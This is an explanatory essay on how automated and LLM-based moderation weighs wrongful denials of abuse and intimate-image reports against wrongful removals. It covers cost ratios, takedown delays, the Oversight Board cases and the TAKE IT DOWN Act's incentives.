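# Asymmetric Error Costs When AI Triages Reports of Abuse, Takedown Requests and Appeals

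## What happens to a report of harm, and the two ways to judge it wrongly

A report is a complaint that asks an online platform to act on a piece of content or an account. A takedown request is a report that asks for removal. The reporter is the person who complains, and the poster is the person whose content or account is reported. Software now judges many reports, and it can make two kinds of mistakes. It can reject a report from someone who is being harassed, or it can remove a post that broke no rule. These mistakes harm different people, and seldom to the same degree.

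*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) traces the long history of automation in this work, from spam filters and keyword lists through image matching to the AI that Facebook described in 2017, and then to 2020, when the pandemic shrank the human workforce and platforms relied far more heavily on automation. The newest tool is the large language model (LLM), which can judge a complaint against a written policy. Large platforms are giving LLMs work that people used to do. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, LLMs have already replaced half of all human review requests, according to Financial Times reporting cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

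### One report from start to finish

In an invented case, Ruth finds that a former boyfriend has posted a photograph of her on a photo-sharing platform. It shows her in underwear in a bedroom, and the caption reads "last summer". She never agreed to its publication, which makes it non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII): sexual images, real or AI-made, shared without the consent of the person shown.

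Ruth opens the reporting form, picks a category, pastes the link and states that she is the woman in the picture. Forms differ between companies. Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* describes a new form with separate options for real and AI-generated images. On Facebook, Ruth could instead describe the problem to an AI support assistant, which Meta (2026) launched worldwide in March. It typically responds in under five seconds.

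The platform can then check whether the picture is a copy of a known violation. Image-matching software turns the picture into a short string of data, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known violations. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft's *Digital Safety Content Report* describes, only finds copies. It does not recognise faces or objects, and nobody can rebuild the picture from the hash. StopNCII.org uses a version of PhotoDNA that lets people make the hash on their own device, without sending the picture to anyone, and participating companies then search for copies. Ruth had not done this beforehand, so there is no match. If she had, matching might have found the photograph without a report from her.

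Matching applies an earlier decision, right or wrong, to every copy of an image. For that reason, Meta's internal teams must generally approve an image before it enters a matching bank, the company told the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against its moderation decisions (*Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures*, 2024). Matching cannot catch a newly generated AI image, because no bank holds its hash yet.

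A classifier then scores the reported content. It is a fairly small model that engineers train on thousands of examples labelled by people, and it returns a number, such as the probability that a picture contains nudity or that a caption contains a threat. Classifiers are fast and cheap to run. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, found that they do well on explicit material but badly on sarcasm, coded language and anything that depends on context. Ruth's photograph would probably get a middling score because it shows some bare skin but has an innocent caption.

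Engineers can give an LLM more to work with, including the text of the rule, the picture, the caption and Ruth's own statement, and get back a verdict with reasons. It costs far more per case than a small model and takes longer, so platforms tend to keep it for the unclear cases that classifiers handle poorly. The expense is easier to bear for reports because there are far fewer of them than posts. LLMs also have biases. Kath and colleagues cite work in which models that had learned mainly to follow instructions labelled too little as abusive, while models with further training on human feedback, partly for safety, labelled too much. The first error would hurt reporters and the second would hurt posters. The verdict can also depend on the prompt's wording, with the same model labelling a veiled insult harmful under one prompt and neutral under another.

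The system uses all this to estimate the probability that Ruth's report is valid. If the probability is above a set threshold, the system upholds the report and the platform removes the photograph. Otherwise, the photograph stays up. Many systems can also escalate a report, which means sending it to a human reviewer instead of deciding it automatically.

A report can also expire before anyone reviews it, which for somebody in Ruth's position has the same effect as a rejection. Meta told the Oversight Board that its system may close a report on nearly any subject, except child sexual abuse material, if the technology detects no high likelihood of a violation and nobody reviews the report within 48 hours. In one of the two cases before the Board, a user reported an explicit AI image resembling an Indian public figure. The system closed the report and then the user's appeal, and Meta removed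 the image only after the Board took up the case. In the other case, Meta had used a matching bank to remove an image resembling an American public figure, and the system closed the poster's appeal. The Board agreed with that removal, so the closures left a wrong decision in place only in the first case, but neither user got a review.

Once the platform reaches a decision, it should notify both parties. Ruth needs to know whether the photograph is gone, and her former boyfriend needs to know which rule he broke and how to object. LLMs can draft these explanations. The last step is the appeal, which Ruth can make if her report is denied and the poster can make if the photograph is removed. LLMs can help here too, by collecting what the person appealing has to add and summarising it for a reviewer. Meta plans to keep people in a key role for the most serious decisions, including appeals by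 users whose accounts it has disabled.

### The two mistakes in a hundred reports

Here, a report is valid if the platform's rules, applied with knowledge of all the facts, require action. A false denial occurs when the platform rejects or ignores a valid report, so the harmful content stays up. A false approval occurs when the platform upholds an invalid report, so the poster wrongly loses content or an account. The figures below are invented and cover 100 reports.

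| | Platform upholds | Platform denies or ignores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 48 (correct) | 12 (false denials) | 60 |
| Invalid reports | 4 (false approvals) | 36 (correct) | 40 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The basic rates all come from these cells and differ mainly in their denominators. Prevalence is the share of incoming reports that are valid (here 60 of 100, or 60%). The miss rate is the share of valid reports that the platform denies (12 of 60, or 20%). Recall is its complement, the share of violating items that the platform removes (48 of 60, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of invalid reports that the platform upholds (4 of 40, or 10%). Precision is the share of removals that were right (48 of 52, or about 92%).

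The last two are easy to confuse. In this table, the false-alarm rate is 10%, but about 8% of removals are wrong, and that second figure would change with prevalence even if the software stayed the same.

Companies publish very little of this information, though Microsoft publishes more than most. In 2025 it received 1,086 requests to remove NCII and acted on 723 of them, or 66.57%. That percentage corresponds to the 52 upheld reports in the table. It doesn't measure prevalence or recall, because some of the 723 requests may have been invalid and some of the other 363 may have come from people in Ruth's position. To fill in the four inner cells, somebody would have to re-judge a sample of both groups with better information.

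Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, doesn't show how errors divide between false denials and false approvals. The system in the table decides 84 of 100 reports correctly. Suppose it upholds reports that score above 0.6, and that 16 reports score between 0.4 and 0.6, half of them valid. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would correct eight false denials and create eight false approvals, so accuracy would stay at 84%.

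| | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 84 | 84 |
| False denials | 12 | 4 |
| False approvals | 4 | 12 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 7% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Precision | 92% | 82% |

Both versions are 84% accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. The first fails to remove content that twelve people had valid complaints about. The second fails four such people and removes content from twelve posters who had done nothing wrong.

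The same difficulty affects the figures that companies quote for their new systems. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a Meta statement that on average its AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and finds 10 percent more actual violations. Meta employees had told the Guardian that the systems often remove posts they should leave alone, particularly in languages other than English. Both accounts could be true, since an average can improve while some groups of users fare worse. Neither of Meta's figures is a miss rate for user reports.

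### Why judging a report differs from scanning every post

Much moderation software was built to scan everything that users upload, where harmful content is much rarer than it is among reports of abuse. Xbox scanned 14.8 billion pieces of content in 2025 and identified 2.5% as harmful or against its rules, according to Pure Xbox's *Xbox Reveals Safety Data For 2025* (2026). Microsoft, which owns Xbox, took action on two-thirds of NCII requests. That gap is wide enough to matter, although the comparison is rough because the Xbox figure covers every kind of violation and both figures record the company's decisions, which may have been wrong.

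At the error rates in the first table, a 20% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, a system that scans 10,000 posts, 250 of which break the rules, catches 200 violations but also removes 975 of the 9,750 harmless posts. Precision falls from 92% to 17%, although the software is the same. Anyone who runs a scanner will therefore rightly set a high threshold. If the same threshold is used for reports, many valid ones will be denied, because it doesn't account for a violation being much more likely once someone has complained. Meta closes reports that show no "high likelihood" of a violation, which runs this risk if the estimate is based on the content alone.

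A report also comes from someone who has asked for help, so denying a valid one fails a particular person who has described the harm, whereas often nobody notices when a scanner misses a post. *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (Hakami, Shafin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 230 students at one American university about online abuse and interviewed 15 of them. It criticises platforms for failing to act even after victims report, and proposes that platforms tell victims how the check on their complaint is progressing. Three-quarters of the respondents were men and most were under 26, so the survey is a poor guide to how often reports fail in general. The paper also cites earlier work in which Black women often did not report harassment because they expected no benefit from it. If that expectation comes from past denials, denying many valid reports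 now will lead to fewer reports later.

The main difference is in the evidence. Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy sets three conditions for removing NCII. The imagery must be non-commercial and come from a private setting; the person must be nude or nearly so, engaged in sexual activity or in a sexually suggestive pose; and there must be a signal that the person did not consent. A model can more or less check the first two from the picture. For the third, Meta accepts a vengeful caption or title, independent sources such as police records or news coverage, or a report from the person in the image. Ruth's photograph has a bland caption and no police file, so her report is the only signal that she did not consent. Even a classifier that scored the picture and caption perfectly could not decide the case without it.

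Recognizing harassment can also depend on context that only the target has. A photograph of a front door looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the woman who lives there moved to get away from the man who posted it. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy requires a report from the target in certain instances, because the report helps the company understand that the person feels harassed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* calls this kind of abuse "highly personal by nature" and harder to detect proactively. The company's published measure of how common it is counts only cases that need no deeper understanding of context, so it leaves out cases like the photograph.

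The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* describes an eight-second video, reportedly AI-generated, that an Instagram user posted in September 2025. It showed a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's automated system flagged the video the next day but did not prioritise it for human review. Two users then reported it for pornography, and one of them, a friend of the woman, appealed. No reviewer looked at either report or the appeal. When the Board raised the case, Meta's experts examined the video, restricted it to adults and left it up. They saw no indication that the woman was a real person, since she had not reported it herself. Meta said the video would have violated its NCII rule if she had. The woman had already closed her account, and her friend told the Board that the video impersonated her.

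The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argues that Meta assessed the video solely under its nudity rule when the complaint was about consent. According to the Oversight Board's fuller record, Meta also considered the NCII rule but found the signal of non-consent missing. Meta told the Board that it did not take a friend's word because it cannot reliably verify whether third parties speak for the person shown, and relying on them could lead it to remove images that consenting adults had shared, which would be false approvals. In its 2024 ruling, the Board had considered a general presumption that intimate images are non-consensual, but rejected it because it risked removing too much. For the 2025 video, the Board ordered removal, held that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default, and recommended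 that users be able to name trusted friends or relatives in advance who may report NCII for them.

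## Deciding how much each mistake costs, and to whom

Both versions of the invented system above judged 84 reports in 100 correctly, so choosing between them requires a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. The cost ratio expresses that judgment as the cost of one false denial divided by the cost of one false approval. At a ratio of 10, wrongly leaving one reporter exposed is as bad as wrongly removing ten posts. The version with 12 false denials and 4 false approvals then costs 124 units, and the version with 4 false denials and 12 false approvals costs 52. At a ratio of one-tenth, the first version costs less. Any threshold implies a ratio, whether or not anyone has written it down, and this is true even for thresholds set by people who object that nobody can weigh such harms in numbers.

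A platform needs a separate ratio for each type of report. To set one, it must first list everyone each mistake would hurt, including people who never contact the platform. It must then estimate how badly and for how long each person would be hurt, and whether anything could undo the harm. Hakami and colleagues' student survey used a single scale that covers all three. It runs from 1 ("It did not affect me at all") through 3 (affected, but able to move on) to 5 (irreparably affected and still feeling it). They wrote it for victims of abuse, but a wrongly banned poster could answer it too.

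The five levels are only ranks, so the next step is to decide how much worse each level is than the one below it. The table uses weights of 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30, and invented guesses about ten people in each position.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform denies a valid NCII report | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 11.0 |
| Platform removes a photograph that was in fact consensual | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
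| Platform removes it and bans the account | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7.4 |

The ratio is 11 if the only penalty is removal, and about 1.5 if the poster also loses the account. With gentler weights (0, 1, 2, 4 and 8), the ratios are 4.9 and 1.3. The first ratio depends heavily on the weights, so a platform should calculate both with several sets of weights and ask both former reporters and wrongly banned posters to fill in the rows. The penalty matters as much as the type of report, whichever weights the platform picks.

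### What denial and silence do to reporters

We need to ask people in Ruth's position if we want to fill in the first row with more than guesses. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 adults in the United States for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*. Someone had created, shared or threatened to share intimate images of each of them without their consent, and five had been minors at the time. The researchers recruited through Instagram advertisements, university mailing lists, social media accounts that victim-survivors follow, and an advocacy organisation. The interviews took place between April and August 2025 and lasted 106 minutes on average, with a trauma-informed consultant present at each. The researchers then coded the transcripts against a 12-item questionnaire on institutional betrayal, which is the further harm an institution does by responding badly to someone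 who depends on it.

Participants complained most often that platforms didn't answer, or answered too late to help. After one woman's photograph had been on Tumblr for two weeks, people had shared and downloaded it so often that she concluded "this is my life forever now". She and others objected strongly to platforms leaving images visible during review. Another participant filled in Google's removal form four to six times, roughly every two or three days, because the sites kept re-uploading the pictures. Each request required finding the images, looking at them and taking new screenshots.

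Outright denial did a different kind of damage, because participants took it as a verdict that what had happened to them did not count. Instagram told one woman that accounts that used her nude photographs as a profile picture and sent her slurs and threats did not violate its terms. One girl reported a man on Discord who had offered her money for sexual images, and the server's moderators banned her for "teen self-endangerment". When she later reported to Reddit, she left out parts of the story for fear of another ban, which made that report harder to judge. Several participants posted less afterwards or left platforms.

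The time until participants could stop reporting ranged from a few hours to two or three years, and two were still reporting. These figures come from 13 people who had at least begun a report, some of whom were recruited through an advocacy group, so they can't show how often platforms fail. The coding scheme was also designed to find betrayal. The study does establish that a denial can add to the harm the perpetrator did, and that some of this added harm lasts for years. That supports putting some people at levels 4 and 5.

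### What wrongful removal does to posters

The closest counterpart for posters is *The emotional and financial impact of de-platforming on creators at the margins* (Are and Briggs, 2023), a survey of 123 Instagram and TikTok users who posted nudity or content related to sex work. Of these, 41 described in full how they had lost content or accounts. One had been earning more than 8,000 a month from subscriptions and was now "lucky" to make more than 3,000. A photographer's income fell from several thousand dollars a month to almost nothing, partly because of the pandemic, and the photographer made up for it by doing more sex work for less money. Others lost contact with clients who had already commissioned work. Several described grief, depression and shame in terms similar to those the 13 victim-survivors used.

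The two studies are of similar quality as testimony. Both rely on volunteers describing their own experience, and Are's participants came largely through her own following of more than 350,000. The survey's weakness is that nobody checked whether the removals were wrong. Both platforms ban sexual solicitation, so some of these posters may have broken the rules as written. In that case, the rule would have caused their losses, not a false approval.

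Journalists have found cases in which the mistake is clearer. More than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans from Instagram and Facebook, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, and Meta often reversed a ban once the BBC raised it. A former teacher in London lost his Instagram account in May over alleged child sexual exploitation, and feared the police would come to his door. After about two months, Instagram wrote that it had got this wrong, then banned him again within hours of the BBC's questions to Meta. A shop owner in Eindhoven lost an account she had spent five years building, and others lost cherished photographs. A man with stage four lung cancer was cut off for 12 days from private groups where patients trade advice about treatment, so his ban may also have hurt patients whose own accounts were not in dispute.

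Some of the harm from losing an account can be reversed, unlike the harm from a leaked photograph. If the platform has kept the data, it can restore the account with its followers and archive, but not the months the user spent without it. CTV News reported that a Calgary musician had waited about 130 days for an answer to his appeal after Meta disabled his business account over the same kind of accusation.

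### Delay as a cost of its own

A platform that makes the right decision late still does some of the harm of a wrong one, and for a public post most of that harm happens early. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, tracked news providers' posts on Facebook and estimated that removing posts prevented only 24–30% of the engagement they would otherwise have had. Half of a post's engagement came within a median of three hours and 83.5% within 48 hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025).

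Those two points are enough to fit a rough curve, in which the share of its views that a post has received *t* hours after posting is 1 − (1 + *t*/0.75)^−0.43. This gives 50% at three hours and 83% at 48. Suppose Ruth's photograph would eventually get 10,000 views, and that one viewer in 5,000 uploads a copy elsewhere.

| Platform removes it after | Views by then | Views prevented | Chance that at least one copy exists |
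|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4,300 | 5,700 | 58% |
| 48 hours | 8,300 | 1,700 | 81% |
| 500 hours | 9,400 | 600 | 85% |

Each hour of delay allows about 88 more views between hours 2 and 48, but only about two between hours 48 and 500. A two-day delay therefore causes most of the damage that a three-week delay would. Views also accumulate from posting, not from the report. If Ruth finds the photograph after a day, it has already had about 78% of its views, and even an instant decision can prevent only the rest.

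The curve comes from news posts, and an intimate picture passed around a school may behave differently. Other measurements of Facebook suggest a steeper start. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) reports that 90% of engagement with US news posts happens in the first 30 hours. Video is slower, and *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites half-lives (the time a post takes to draw half its reactions) of 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. On YouTube, removal after 48 hours would still come well before the halfway point.

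Delay does more harm when people copy a post, because each copy can lead to more. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, a harmful post directly produces *n* further harmful posts on average, with *n* below 1, so the whole chain averages 1/(1 − *n*) posts, or five if *n* is 0.8. If the platform removes each post in that chain after it has produced half the posts it otherwise would, *n* falls to 0.4 and the chain shrinks to 1.7 posts, a reduction of 67%. If *n* starts at 0.4, the same speed shortens the chain by only 25%. Fast removal is therefore most valuable for the material that people copy most, provided the platform also removes the copies.

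Actual delays are long. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used a year of records that platforms filed under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. They estimated that content platforms labelled illegal stayed up for an average of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 87 on Instagram. On TikTok, the average was 6 days for NCII, 5 for defamation and 4 for harassment. They then simulated how posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removal prevented at least 95% of the exposure when the average delay was under nine hours, about 60% when it was a day, and practically none when it was more than 46 days.

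However, much of that time passes before anyone complains. Platforms report a median of under 24 hours between notice and action, so faster triage can recover only part of the loss. Truong and colleagues also warn that tight deadlines push platforms to remove lawful posts. Delay also harms posters, since a wrongly banned shop stays shut while its case is open.

### Hiding content while the case is open

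A platform can avoid some of this by hiding the reported content until it decides. Truong and colleagues suggest reduced visibility for cases that need a careful look, and the woman whose photograph spread from Tumblr asked for content to be taken down first and then reviewed.

Hiding a photograph during review creates two decisions, whether to hide it and whether to delete it, and each has its own ratio of harms from the two possible errors. If Ruth's report is valid, she files it after two hours, and the review ends at hour 48, leaving the photograph up in the meantime exposes her to about 4,000 views and perhaps a permanent copy. If the report is invalid, hiding the photograph means the poster goes two days without a holiday snapshot that will be just as good afterward. A report that is too weak to justify deletion can therefore still justify hiding the photograph for those two days.

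A temporary hold does less harm than deletion only if the content keeps its value. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, found that the median tweet gets half its first day's views within about 80 minutes, and that roughly 95% of tweets get hardly any views after 24 hours. A news post hidden for two days therefore loses nearly its whole audience. The platform could show the restored post as if it were new, which would help a feature article but not an election-morning warning that a polling station has moved. For such posts, a temporary hold does about as much harm as deletion, and anyone can silence an opponent for a day by filing a report.

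Hiding content also does little harm only if someone finishes the review. If the case expires while the content is hidden, the poster suffers the same harm as from any other false approval, and may not receive a notice. Even short holds have some effect. A creator in Are and Briggs's survey whose TikTok posts were each held in review for six to eight hours described feeling constantly watched.

### How the ratio changes with the type of report

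The ratios below are rough judgements, and they assume that the only penalty is removal, except in the last row.

| Type of report | Harm from a false denial | Harm from a false approval | Does hiding help? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images | Lasting exposure; copies that nobody can recall | Usually the loss of one picture | Yes | Far above 1 |
| Threats | Fear, possibly injury | Loss of a joke, lyric or quotation | Partly | Far above 1 if credible |
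| Impersonation | Fraud, damaged relationships | Loss of a parody or a namesake's profile | Yes | Above 1 |
| Defamation | Damage to reputation and work | Suppression of a true accusation | Sometimes | Near 1, either way |
| Political speech | Varies; grave if it incites violence | Loss to the speaker and to the public | Rarely | Often below 1 |
| Account bans | An offender keeps posting | Loss of income, archive and contacts | Only if brief | Near 1 or below |

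A threat sent in a private message has one reader, and its harm depends on what the sender does next rather than on how many people see it, so the platform has to act before the sender does. Removing the message can also destroy evidence. One of the 13 victim-survivors deleted abusive Discord messages that she couldn't bear to see, and then could not report them. A platform that removes a threat should keep a copy for the recipient and the police.

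Impersonation can do more harm than the image alone suggests. Another participant in the same study found photographs of herself in leggings on a fake account aimed at the Muslim community she came from. Pictures that were harmless among her friends were dangerous there, but a reviewer who judged them only by how much skin they showed would see almost no harm in refusing to remove them.

The asymmetry is weaker for defamation, because a platform can seldom tell a false accusation from a true one, and wrongly approving a takedown request may remove a warning that other people needed. The asymmetry can reverse for political speech, because a wrongful removal harms the audience as well as the speaker, and the harm is often irreversible by the time of an appeal. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) describes activists and journalists in the Middle East who said that Facebook's algorithms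 had removed their accounts after misclassifying their posts as support for terrorism. But a political topic alone doesn't determine which error is worse, since a post about a candidate can also be a threat to her family or NCII, such as a sexual deepfake of her.

An account ban is a penalty, and a platform can give it its own ratio. It could remove Ruth's photograph on moderately strong evidence but demand much stronger evidence before closing the account, since removal already stops most of the harm and a determined abuser can open another account. Setting a ratio is harder for accusations of child abuse, where a false denial may leave a child at risk and a false approval labels an innocent person an abuser. The ratio may look ordinary because both harms are enormous, so it is worth recording the size of each harm as well as the ratio. When both mistakes are this serious, the platform has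 reason to spend more on checking each case.

### When the poster is the victim

So far the reporter has been the person who needs protection. Suppose instead that Ruth writes a post describing what her former boyfriend did, including his name and a screenshot of the caption, and he reports it as harassment. If the system upholds his report, it silences the victim. A high cost ratio for harassment reports makes this more likely, because it pushes the system towards upholding them no matter who files them.

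This overlap is common among the posters researchers have studied. Are and Briggs recruited only people who had both received negative comments and lost content or an account, because an earlier study had found waves of such comments before removals. In *The assemblages of flagging and de-platforming against marginalised content creators*, Are (2023) interviewed users who believed they had lost their accounts because of malicious reports, and treated such reports as a form of online abuse. The users could rarely see who had reported them or why the platform had acted, so their beliefs justify investigation but can't be used to count false approvals.

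A blanket rule can harm the same person it helps. The woman whose photograph spread from Tumblr had tried for years to get her images off the site, and had prepared a lawsuit. Tumblr removed them only when it banned all nudity after a 2018 US law on sex trafficking. The ban eliminated one kind of false denial but also removed every consensual nude picture, and sharing consensual images had been part of her recovery.

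It therefore makes sense to assess the error costs for personal testimony separately. A false denial leaves an accused person exposed to a claim that may be untrue. A false approval removes a victim's account of the abuse, perhaps the only public one, and teaches the abuser that reporting works. The ratio for ordinary harassment doesn't apply when the person reporting a post is the one it accuses.

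### What the mistakes cost the platform

All the harms above fall on people. The platform's own costs are reviewers' wages, lost advertising, bad publicity, and fines where the law provides for them. Harm to users affects the platform only to the extent that it affects its finances. Hakami and colleagues point out that abuse leads people to close accounts or use them less, which reduces advertising revenue. One of the 13 victim-survivors gave up Meta's services entirely.

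Suppose a user brings in $50 a year. If one in ten reporters leaves after a wrongful denial, each false denial costs the firm $5 on average. If one in five posters leaves after a wrongful removal, each false approval costs it $10. The ratio of false-denial cost to false-approval cost is therefore 0.5 for the firm, compared with 11 for the people involved, as shown in the table at the start of this section. The gap widens if the woman in the photograph has no account, because the firm has no customer to lose. The content may also earn money while it stays up. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, quoted in UTS's *Government regulation can effectively curb social media dangers*, argues that social networks have little incentive to fight harmful content because their business depends on monetising attention.

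Commercial pressure doesn't always favour posters. Meta has little commercial reason to care about a shop with 5,000 followers, however much it matters to its owner, at least until a journalist asks about it. Legal risk can also push a firm strongly towards removing posts. Are and Briggs describe platforms removing posts by sex educators, athletes and lingerie brands after the 2018 law made it risky to host anything that might look like trafficking. A firm left to itself will tend to neglect whichever mistake costs it less, and a law that penalises only one kind of mistake can change which one it neglects.

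## Meeting the deadlines and penalties that the law attaches to each mistake

Under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a false denial of a request to remove an intimate image can be expensive for a platform, while a false approval costs it almost nothing. The Act makes it a crime, with some exceptions, to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images (NCII). This provision took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. The Act also gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images on request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement, which took effect a year later.

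### What the Take It Down Act requires

The removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and "primarily" provide a forum for user-generated content, and to any that publish NCII as a regular part of their business. It exempts email, broadband providers and sites that mostly carry material they selected themselves. An FTC business guide lists messaging and gaming platforms alongside social media. The Act doesn't define "primarily", and the law firm ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) warns that the duty could also cover collaboration tools and hosting services.

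The person in the image, or someone she has authorised, must make the request in writing. The request must include a physical or electronic signature, enough information to find the image, contact details, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. The statement should include any relevant information that would help the platform determine whether the image is consensual. The Act doesn't require a police report or proof of identity, and according to the FTC, a person without an account can file. A friend can file only with authorisation, so the woman whose friend reported the AI-generated video on Instagram would have had to authorise the friend or file herself.

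Once it receives a valid request, the platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In that time it must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". Read literally, that phrase excludes cropped or recoloured copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), another law firm's guide, points out that nobody yet knows which efforts count as reasonable, and suggests perceptual hashing, which can also detect altered copies. The FTC advises platforms to use hashes to stop a removed image from reappearing, but the Act doesn't require them to.

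The deadline conflicts with Meta's practice of closing some reports that nobody has reviewed within 48 hours. If such a report is a valid request under the Act, Meta will have missed the deadline and broken the law by the time it closes the case.

The Act also covers less than some platforms' own rules. Its definition of an intimate image comes from a 2022 law that lets victims sue, and requires uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples, sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct. Ruth is wearing underwear in her photograph, so the Act probably doesn't apply to it, but a rule like Meta's, which includes nearly nude people, would. A platform with such a rule that checked only the statute could lawfully deny her request, but this would be a false denial under its own policy.

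The criminal part of the Act distinguishes "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", which include AI-made images, but the removal part mentions only the former. A court might therefore conclude that platforms need not remove deepfakes on request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis written for members of Congress. But the analysis also notes that the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which seems the stronger argument. The FTC's guide treats deepfakes as covered.

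### What the Act gives the poster

The Take It Down Act has no penalty for a false request and no counter-notice, which is a formal objection that a poster can file to get an image restored. American copyright law has had both since the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. If a poster sends a counter-notice under that law, the platform generally has to restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can owe damages. A person who lies in a Take It Down request might still be liable under some other law, such as defamation, but the poster would first have to find out who filed the request, and the Take It Down Act doesn't require the platform to tell the poster anything.

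The FTC's guide has the same gap. In it, the FTC asks platforms to give each request a number and to tell requesters whether the image has been removed and, if not, why, but it gives no equivalent advice about posters. Orrick recommends notifying both parties, and the Act does not prevent a platform from doing so or from offering its own appeal.

If the poster sues, the Act protects the platform from liability for "any claim" based on removing an image in good faith, even if the image later proves lawful. However, this protection requires facts or circumstances that make the unlawful publication "apparent". ZwillGen observes that it is therefore most certain in the easiest cases. If Ruth's photograph had shown her nude and her former boyfriend had produced a message in which she seemed to agree to its publication, it would be hard to call unlawful publication apparent.

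A platform that loses this protection still faces little legal risk. US courts have usually dismissed users' lawsuits over removed posts by applying Section 230 of the Communications Act, which shields platforms from many claims about user content. The First Amendment can also protect a platform's choices about what to host, as the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* explains.

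### When upholding a doubtful request becomes cheaper

We can now compare the legal costs of the two decisions. Let *p* be the probability that a request is valid, *e* the probability that a wrongful denial ends in a penalty, *F* the size of that penalty, and *W* the average legal cost of a wrongful removal. Denying the request has an expected cost of *p* × *e* × *F*. Upholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*. Upholding is cheaper when

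*p* > *W* / (*W* + *eF*).

If the Act's protection always held and cost nothing to invoke, *W* would be zero, and upholding would be cheaper for any request with any chance of being valid. More realistically, suppose that one wrongly removed poster in 1,000 sues and that the platform spends $10,000 getting the case dismissed, so *W* is $10. If the FTC obtained the maximum penalty, $53,088 per violation, for one wrongful denial in 100, a wrongful denial would cost $531 on average. The break-even probability would then be 10/541, or 1.8%, so the platform would save money by upholding a request it thought 98% likely to be invalid.

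The table repeats the calculation for other enforcement rates, and for a *W* of $100 in case the protection proves weak.

| Share of wrongful denials penalised | Expected penalty per wrongful denial | Break-even if *W* is $10 | Break-even if *W* is $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $5,309 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | $531 | 1.8% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $53 | 16% | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 | 65% | 95% |

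The result depends at least as much on enforcement as on the protection for removals. In the bottom row, the platform has a legal reason to deny requests that are more likely than not to be valid. The invented scoring in the previous section rated the harm of denying a valid NCII report at 11 times the harm of removing a consensual photograph. With *W* at $10, the legal costs would have the same ratio if the FTC penalised about one wrongful denial in 480. At a higher rate, platforms would have reason to remove more than those harms justify, and at a lower rate, less.

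The $53,088 penalty is a maximum, and the FTC Act reserves such penalties for companies that knew, or should fairly have known, that the rule prohibited what they did. The Take It Down Act punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply". An honest mistake in a hard case is therefore less likely to lead to a penalty than a request that nobody read. But each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation, so an image left up for ten days could cost a company half a million dollars.

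The calculation also assumes that a denial is unlawful only if the image really was non-consensual. ZwillGen describes another reasonable reading, in which a request is "valid" as soon as the form is complete. On that reading, the platform risks the penalty whenever it denies a complete request. At an enforcement rate of one in 100, denial costs $531 and removal costs at most $10, so removal is cheaper even when the platform is sure that the request is false.

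Platforms also have less reason to check requests. If *W* is $10, a platform that upholds every request without review has an expected legal cost of at most $10 per request. A human review that costs $15 can't save that much in legal costs, however accurate it is. A platform that wants to protect posters will have to justify the cost of those reviews on other grounds.

### Enforcement since May 2026

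In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Reddit and Discord, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May the FTC opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them (FTC, 2026).

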